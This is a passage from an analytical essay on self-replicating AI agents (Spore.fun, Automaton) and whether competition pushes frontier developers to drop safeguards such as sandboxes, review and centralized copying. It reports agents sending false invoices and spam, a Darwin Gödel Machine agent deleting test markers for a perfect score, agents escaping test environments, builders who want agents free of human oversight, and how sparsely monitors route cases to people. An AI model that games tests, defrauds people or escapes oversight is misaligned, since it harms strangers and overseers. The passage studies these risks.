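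A developer that stopped releasing models would lose little besides the free improvements and goodwill that open models attract. Most of the burden would fall on people who rely on such models: academics who need to examine the weights, small companies that can't afford to train their own, and hospitals or other users that want to keep data on their own machines. Some could use a supervised service instead, but they would depend on its owner's prices and permission. A ban on future releases also wouldn't stop people from fine-tuning and merging the models they already have.

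## Spore.fun and other agents set up to reproduce on open networks

Some developers want the opposite of what Müller and colleagues propose, and have built AI agents to earn money, pay for their own computing and reproduce without asking anyone. An early attempt, without language models, ran on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2022. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes this attempt as an experiment in open-ended evolution, meant to create an artificial agent that lives for itself instead of serving as a tool for people. Spore.fun, which started in December 2024, tried something similar with language models and real money.

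### How a Spore.fun agent earns the right to reproduce

Marvin Tong, the founder of a computing network called Phala, developed Spore.fun with Phala's team. Its agents support themselves by issuing crypto tokens, units of digital property that people can buy and sell online. The tokens have no other use, so their price depends almost entirely on how much attention they get. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe the life cycle:

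1. A new agent creates its own token and an account on the social network X.
2. It posts jokes, price news and replies to attract buyers, and pays for its computing from its token treasury.
3. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, a routine creates a wallet and a token for a child and copies the parent's "genome" to it. The genome is a file of settings, such as how often to post.
4. If the token misses the target within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and any money left goes into a common treasury.

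The valuation is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. If there are a billion tokens, the valuation reaches $500,000 when one sells for a twentieth of a cent, even if buyers have paid far less than $500,000 in total.

The crypto writer 0xjs lists the project's ten rules, including that only AI may create AI, that agents must earn their own resources, and that agents that fail must destroy themselves. According to 0xjs, an agent keeps 10% of its own tokens, and each child gives 5% of its tokens to its parent. If a child's token reached the $500,000 target, the parent's share would be worth $25,000 on paper.

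### The safeguards that Spore.fun dropped and kept

| Safeguard | Did Spore.fun drop it? | What control remained |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized copying | Mostly | The developers wrote the copying routine, but agents triggered it |
| Explicit culling | No | The developers wrote the survival rule and kept a kill switch |
| Capped resource pool | Yes | Agents could spend only what their tokens brought in |
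| Frozen reproduction code | Mostly not | The developers wrote the code that makes offspring and the rule for who becomes a parent |
| Sandbox | Yes | X, the server network and the trading sites could cut agents off |

Tong calls the servers a "sandbox", but unlike the sandboxes around AlphaEvolve's programs, they protect the agent from outsiders. Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the server's owner can't look into or alter. This didn't stop the agent from posting to strangers and selling them tokens.

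People still did much of the selecting. Traders decided which tokens reached $500,000, and *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that a parent's token holders also voted on the traits and purpose of its children. The $500,000 threshold was a predefined benchmark, and the developers had decided what would happen to agents on either side of it. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasizes that selection came from markets and online attention instead of predefined benchmarks, but that is true only of the price.

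Selection by traders resembles Boudry's example of thousands of farmers breeding animals without a central plan. But a farmer who breeds a bad-tempered bull has to live with it, whereas a trader can sell a token within minutes and only needs to guess what other traders will buy. Traders' choices therefore give much less assurance that the agents will be useful or well behaved.

### Fourteen agents in five generations

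Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, about 95% of them replies. They also traced the agents' life cycles through the public record of token trades and held two hour-long interviews with core developers.

| Generation | Agents | Average offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

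By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still alive. Its wallet held about $114,000 and its token was valued at $1.1 million, down 97% from the $40 million that 0xjs reported in the first week.

Later generations left fewer offspring, when they should have left more if selection had been improving the agents and other things had been equal. But demand for such tokens had also collapsed, so the numbers don't show whether the agents got better or worse. The fixed threshold makes this problem worse, because if demand halved, a token that would have reached $600,000 would reach only $300,000, and its agent would die instead of reproducing.

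The agents differed very little. All of them used the same language model. The design called for random changes to the genome, but the first two children, Adam and Eve, had identical code. They differed in their memories, which stored the mentions and replies each received on X.

After about two weeks, a developer suggested letting the community add traits to their offspring. Adam posted that its children should have no such features, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this "cultural speciation" and attribute it to the two agents' different experiences. They may be right, but this is only one pair of agents, and language models can answer the same question differently by chance. A better test, which could be run in a sandbox, would be to ask many copies of each agent the same question, then swap their memories and ask again.

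It is also doubtful that the agents passed this difference on without human help. The copying routine copied the genome, and Hu and Rong do not describe it copying the memory. Tong wrote a memo that turned the agents' disagreement into different rules for their descendants. Adam's were to launch their tokens without protection from predatory traders, and Eve's were to accept proposals from people and set aside fixed shares of their money.

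The predatory traders, known as snipers, were people or bots that bought up a new token the moment it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. After they wiped out an early generation, the developers spread each launch over seven candidate tokens. When users complained, the developers wrote a more complicated defense that abandoned any launch with suspicious early buying. Hu and Rong compare this arms race to the one in Tierra. But Spore.fun's developers programmed the defenses, which is closer to ordinary software maintenance than to what happened in Tierra, where the organisms evolved their own. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such interventions compromise the experiment as a test of evolution, and that the experiment did not demonstrate open-ended evolution.

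### What the open network added

Hu and Rong argue that worlds like Tierra stopped producing novelty because they were closed, and that an open environment might avoid this. Spore.fun's environment did produce surprises. Besides the snipers, some users found that if they repeated an insult until it filled an agent's memory, the agent began repeating it too. A simulation would probably have missed both problems, because its designers would have had to anticipate them.

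The developers learned something useful from this about how agents fare online, but the case study reports no new skill in the agents that would have been hard to produce in a controlled run. The designers had built in the agents' abilities to post on social media and launch tokens.

The surprises came from removing the sandbox, not from letting agents trigger their own copying. The developers could have left the agents on X and in the market while approving each birth themselves. With only 13 births, even an hour of review for each would have taken 13 hours over several months. The only major drawback of centralized copying would have been breaking the project's rule that only AI creates AI.

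Phala advertises Spore.fun as producing adaptive intelligence "surpassing human-designed systems" but offers no measurements. 0xjs, who was hopeful about the project's future, called it "mainly a hype token" at the time. People can want to own a token even if its agent isn't good at anything, so a high price shows only that there was demand for the token.

Closed experiments have meanwhile continued to produce results. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied how the ability to copy and another ability can evolve together in a simulation. Researchers can repeat such runs and change one condition at a time, which nobody could do with the crypto market of early 2025, though the work doesn't show that closed worlds can keep producing novelty forever.

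### Why the builders wanted agents to run free

*A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (Tong, 2024) argues that AI designed only by people will have human limitations, and that to overcome them AI would have to control its own creation and break free from human oversight. Tong's ultimate goal was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which Tong believed people must cultivate because they cannot design it. The launch post also likens the project's appeal to the pleasure of watching an ant farm, and warns that it is "not designed to make you rich".

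Phala had a commercial interest because the agents rented its servers, but Tong's stated reasons have little to do with keeping up with competitors. Evidence that a safeguard has only minor drawbacks will not persuade people to keep it if they see human control as the defect they are trying to fix.

Others also aim to put agents beyond anyone's control. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes a wider trend of combining language-model agents with tamper-resistant hardware and blockchains, so that an agent can hold the keys to its own wallet.

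Sigil Wen, who released a self-funding agent called Automaton in early 2026, thinks it is safer to build autonomous AI openly than behind closed doors and expects agents eventually to outnumber people, according to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Openness helps outsiders find problems. Hu and Rong could study Spore.fun because its trades were public. But developers can publish code and records without giving up control of copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs, for example, let He test its developers' explanation for their results.

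Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to Wen's project in February 2026. ForkLog reported his argument that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI is bad for the world and currently produces "slop" instead of solving useful problems. On this view, human selection is valuable because it keeps the agents working on things people need.

### Automaton and other projects of 2026

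Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software that anyone can download. Each agent pays for a server and a language model from its own wallet. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, and when the balance reaches zero, it stops. It can edit its own code as it runs. If it succeeds, it can fund a child and write the child's starting instructions.

The agent has a short "constitution" that it cannot change and that every child inherits. It forbids harm, spam and fraud, and requires the agent to accept death rather than break the first law. The person who started the agent can audit every change to its code.

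Automaton's developers fixed a statement of values and left reproduction to the agents, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers fixed the rule for choosing parents. Automaton's approach probably gives weaker protection, because the statement's effect depends on how each agent interprets it. An agent that interprets "spam" narrowly could contact more customers, earn more and fund more children.

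In its description, Conway Research explains what the software should do but reports no results. TBPN Digest repeats a claim that thousands of agents were already running and that some used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This is evidence of spending, but it doesn't show that any agent covered its costs or that any line of descendants lasted.

A test by an outside group suggests that earning a living is hard for AI agents. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours, the agents earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on model use, or $400 per agent, plus another $360 on purchases. One sent strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

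Three days is a short time to start a business, and these agents did not have Automaton's constitution. But if a few of those invoices had been paid, the agent that sent them would have finished with the most revenue, and a rule that selects by earnings, like Spore.fun's, would have favored it as a parent.

Agents from a company called iLands have also struggled. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails in which they asked journalists for work or money. One agent wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and that every action drained its budget. Tangermann does not report that any of the agents reproduced. In both cases, strangers bore part of the burden of running agents without a sandbox.

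In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods, but they expect this to become possible soon. Costs are falling quickly. They cite one model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, so an agent using it around the clock would need to earn only about $24 a day.

Qu and colleagues also consider who would control the earnings of an agent's offspring. Each could keep its own money, or all could share a wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the funds. They could also keep separate wallets but pay the developer a share of any surplus. The researchers expect the last two arrangements to appear first because developers profit from them. The profit motive could therefore preserve some human control, though much less with separate wallets than with a shared one.

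*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) examines whether a network of server agents started by one person could survive and grow with no further human help. The researchers tested the agents on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers before any full-scale release. Experimenters can evidently reproduce much of an open market in isolation, although a replica can't show how real people would respond.

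### How far this applies to large developers

These projects provide little evidence of what a large developer would gain by dropping the safeguards. Spore.fun produced 13 offspring in total, while a single Darwin Gödel Machine run made 80 attempts. Nobody ran a controlled version of Spore.fun for comparison. Its agents also used a language model from early 2025 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable.

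The agents could not improve that model, either. Automaton's agents also rent models such as Claude and GPT, so much of any improvement in these agents comes from other companies' work. A large developer could let agents change how a model is trained and give them far more computing power. We can't infer what would happen then from the absence of new abilities in Spore.fun.

A large developer also has less reason to make agents earn their own running costs, because it already owns or rents the computers and can pay for a promising agent that brings in no money. Some researchers at such companies favor boundaries around agent economies. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect a large AI agent economy to emerge with few barriers between it and the human one. They discuss ways to design agent markets that people can steer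 safely. Their paper is a research proposal and does not commit Google to anything.

Small projects still depend on larger companies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that owning a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since operators can still shut down the model or servers it relies on. Hu and Rong found a similar dependence on X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. These companies can stop an agent even if its maker has given up the power to do so, but they would have to notice it first. They have much less control over an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer.

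## Frontier developers: would competition make them drop the safeguards?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have different motives from the people behind Spore.fun. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly asked for more human control over AI. But a company that valued all five safeguards might still drop some if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it.

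### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, expressed this worry as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which depends on chance, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

score = c − s

builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

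Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum of µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses

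s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry that its own AI would be dangerous.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead:

s = Δ / e

again up to 1, where Δ is the gap between the best team and the runner-up. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader can then afford a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to try. With half the lead, the leader could afford only half the safety.

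The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities all increase the danger here. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of knowledge surprising. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut safety. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

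The model treats safety as a single quantity, and each unit of it slows progress by the same amount. The five safeguards differ in how much they slow progress. Centralized copying barely slows AlphaEvolve, so a team would gain almost nothing by dropping it, while freezing a poor meta agent held the Hyperagents system back badly. A team under pressure would presumably start by dropping whichever safeguards slowed it most. The model also assumes a race that ends once, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can lose a lead and win it back.

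### How long a lead lasts

How much a safeguard matters in a race depends on how much it slows a developer and how far ahead the developer is. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and both would otherwise progress at the same steady pace. The leader's safeguards slow it by 5%, and the rival uses none. The leader then loses 0.05 months of its lead every month, so

time until the lead is gone = 3 / 0.05 = 60 months

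A company could reasonably accept safeguards that let its lead last five years, which is a long time in this industry. If the safeguards slow the company by 25%, the lead lasts only 12 months, and its board would probably start asking which safeguards it could do without. A one-off delay has a limited effect, since a two-week pause shortens the lead by only two weeks.

The calculation assumes steady progress, which may be wrong. If the leader's better models made its research 6% faster than the rival's, that would more than cancel a 5% slowdown, and the leader would stay ahead indefinitely. With a 25% slowdown, it would still lose its lead after about 15 months.

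Some safeguards can also slow a team by a larger percentage when AI speeds up the rest of its work. Suppose a research team spends 19 days on each improvement and a person spends one more day reviewing it. The review slows the team by 5%. If AI cuts the 19 days to three and the review still takes one, it slows the team by 25%. The safeguard is no stricter, but the three-month lead now lasts 12 months instead of 60. Something like this has already begun. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude generates more of the code.

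### What developers have written about rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for managing severe risks, and both sets of rules allow for a rival that doesn't follow them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. If another developer releases a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support this.

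The last condition makes the clause milder than the behavior in the racing model, where teams undercut one another. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but could not become less careful than that rival. Two companies that both obeyed such a clause could not drive each other's safeguards to the lowest level, since neither could become the less careful one. A third company without the clause could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

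Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic gave a reason close to the racing argument, that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

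An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular situations involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the rate of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
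- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risk well, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix leaves out, but it doesn't commit to it. This closely resembles the racing model's equilibrium when capabilities are public, in which a leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. The promise is weakest when the lead is small, which is also when the danger in the model is greatest.

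*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right to me only if "honest" is read narrowly, since writing down an exception also makes it easier to use. However, a clause that permits a company to loosen its safeguards is not evidence that the company has done so.

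Both companies had already relaxed their rules on self-copying, and neither gave competition as the reason. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without help. Reaching the threshold used to trigger stronger safeguards automatically. After the change it only prompted further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that a model at that level would not need the stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI made the same ability a "research category", which means that OpenAI studies it but requires no safeguards for it. OpenAI made this change because it considered its understanding of the threat too immature. Competition therefore can't weaken these companies' rules on self-copying much further, because the rules already require little.

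### Asking for limits while speeding up

Developers have also tried to change how they compete. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Fortune (2026) reported. In November, he suggested "common limits", under which developers would agree not to train models past a certain level until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

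The level could depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss generally means a stronger model. Kaplan responded for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's loss figures. Kaplan supported shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

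In the racing model, which assumes that each team acts alone, publishing such figures would make things worse, because teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also hinder trust and agreement, and that teams with an agreement could move away from the equilibrium. Publishing loss curves is therefore more likely to help if an agreement follows soon after.

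So far, the companies have not slowed down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). During the same period, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. If Anthropic wants everyone to slow down but won't do it alone, that would explain both facts. They also suggest that the racing model describes the companies' conduct better than their statements do.

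### How much of the research AI now does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several ways to track AI's role in its own development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation.

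By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude also did the rating, so the exact share is uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

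OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured the hand-over differently, reporting that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

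A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages can't be compared, because Anthropic estimated a share of all research work, while OpenAI estimated a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

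Globaia's summary of METR's findings attributes about 80% of the speedup at Anthropic to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It says METR estimated an overall speedup of 2 times but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A doubling would be close to the point at which Anthropic's policy counts a model as "highly capable", although the policy refers to overall AI progress and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If Anthropic decided it had passed that point, its promise to delay while clearly ahead would become relevant.

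As AI does more of the work, people see less of it. According to IT之家, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. Another monitor scans records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. An alarming record therefore reaches a person only if software ranks it near the top. This may still catch more than a few tired human reviewers would, but people now rely on the ranking.

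None of this alone gives the models control over their own copying. Claude can write the code that trains its successor, but the training run also needs a large share of the company's computers, and people decide whether to provide them. If Claude writes unusually good training code, the company may benefit, but Claude doesn't leave more descendants. Similarly, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote every change while a fixed controller chose the parents.

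People choose which models to train and release based on evidence that AI increasingly produces. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems inside a company could have opportunities to manipulate how the company trains their successors and judges their safety. If that happened, people would still make the decisions, but the models would have indirectly influenced them.

### What a stronger sandbox cost OpenAI

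Both companies have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both. OpenAI's response provides unusual evidence because it included figures on how tighter controls affected the company's research.

In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Even if all of its research had stopped for those two weeks, the pause would have used up only about 15% of a three-month lead, and some of the work continued.

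On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

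The true loss was probably larger, because researchers would have preferred to use that computing power on their best model. Still, a developer can apparently tighten a sandbox during a race without leaving its computers idle. The ability to redirect computing power also limits what the restriction achieves. OpenAI points out that computing power barred from one use will naturally go to another, so a rule covering one model doesn't necessarily slow a company's overall progress.

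OpenAI added these controls in response to failures and warning signs, as a company might after any serious security problem. They show that competition doesn't always prevent a developer from strengthening a safeguard, but they are weaker evidence about whether it will keep maintaining one that has worked for years without incident.

### Commercial reasons to keep control

Some safeguards protect a developer's income. A frontier developer that sells access to a model loses much of its advantage if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without paying to train it. The developer therefore has a strong reason to control where the weights go, even if it doesn't care about evolution.

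Unplanned copies are also expensive. Qu and colleagues cited a cost of one dollar an hour to run one model. At that rate, 10,000 unauthorized agents would use $7.2 million of computing in 30 days, and a frontier model could cost much more. The company could otherwise use that computing to serve customers or train its next model. If it notices such agents, it will want to shut them down, whether or not they are dangerous.

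This interest has limits. In May 2025 Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, saying the threats the standard addressed did not require it. An AI agent that works on a company's internal systems can have access much like an employee's, so defenses designed to stop outside thieves may not stop it. A company also has less reason to worry about copies on someone else's computers if the copies don't compete with its products.

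Secrecy can protect one safeguard while making others harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial concern, and the cuts might slow the race a little, but they also keep outsiders from checking METR's conclusions.

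Customers put a different kind of pressure on developers, because a business that uses a coding agent wants it to follow instructions and not delete the tests it is supposed to pass. If agents became selfish in Hendrycks's sense, many customers would leave. But customers can judge only what they see. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that earned a perfect score by removing the markers would have looked excellent to anyone who saw only the score. Customers also cannot tell whether a developer bred a model in a sandbox or how many people reviewed the changes, so they are unlikely to pay extra for sandboxing or review.

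### What the laws require

New American laws mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes both laws and reports that fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the act covers.

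Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a company had quietly stopped doing something it promised, which a published framework alone would not reveal.

The European Union has more power to punish. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the law might not cover much of the copying, changing and selecting that developers do, since they do most of it before they have anything to sell.

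These laws largely leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. None establishes the central human control over AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues propose, or a general ban on agents that edit the code for making their successors. Their closest requirement is that companies deal with broad categories of risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

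Disclosure can still slow the loss of safeguards. A company that has publicly promised to use a sandbox will find it harder to remove the sandbox unnoticed, and rivals can see that the promise still stands. In the racing model, a team cuts safety partly because it expects others to do the same. A reliable audit could weaken that expectation. The laws would help more with this if they required companies to report on the five safeguards specifically.

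### Which safeguards would go first

Of the safeguards, the capped resource pool will probably last longest. Developers pay for every hour of computing, so they have good reason to decide how much their agents can use. But they won't necessarily keep the cap low. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at list prices.

Companies that sell access to their models will probably keep centralized copying too, at least for lasting copies of the weights. They have already given it up for temporary helpers, since OpenAI's counts of agents running at once include "subagents" that other agents started. Developers that publish their weights give up this safeguard when they do, and competition for users can lead them to publish.

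Developers will almost certainly keep deciding which models to release and which to retire, so explicit culling will continue, at least formally. Competition is more likely to affect how strict the rules for culling are. A company that withholds a finished model because it failed a safety test could lose months of sales while a rival's model is available. OpenAI's and Anthropic's provisions about rivals cover this situation, either by allowing lower requirements or by not promising to delay.

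The sandbox is more vulnerable to competition. Developers lose little by using it while an agent trains on tasks that fit inside it, but customers want agents that can browse the web, send email and change real files. Each new permission makes the product more useful but leaves the agent less contained. Developers may keep adding permissions until something goes wrong and then tighten the rules, as OpenAI did in July, but this works only if they can recover from the failures.

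Competition puts pressure on frozen reproduction code before the other safeguards, mainly on the code that makes successors. Developers have little competitive reason to let models choose which of their successors to develop, since in Hyperagents, agents that chose the parents did not measurably outperform the designers' rule. But The Next Web reported that Claude was already writing 80% of Anthropic's code, and a company that barred its agents from working on training code would give up some of their most valuable work. Frontier developers have therefore largely stopped freezing the code that makes successors, if they ever did, and rely on people to review the changes instead. I expect competition to erode that review first, because it slows a developer more as the rest of its work gets faster.

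Developers could reduce review time by letting the system evolve and then freezing it, as in Hyperagents, and checking the training code only once before each major run. If agents made 10,000 changes between runs and each took ten minutes to review, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours. If a team of ten instead spent a full week reviewing the finished version, that would take 400 hours.
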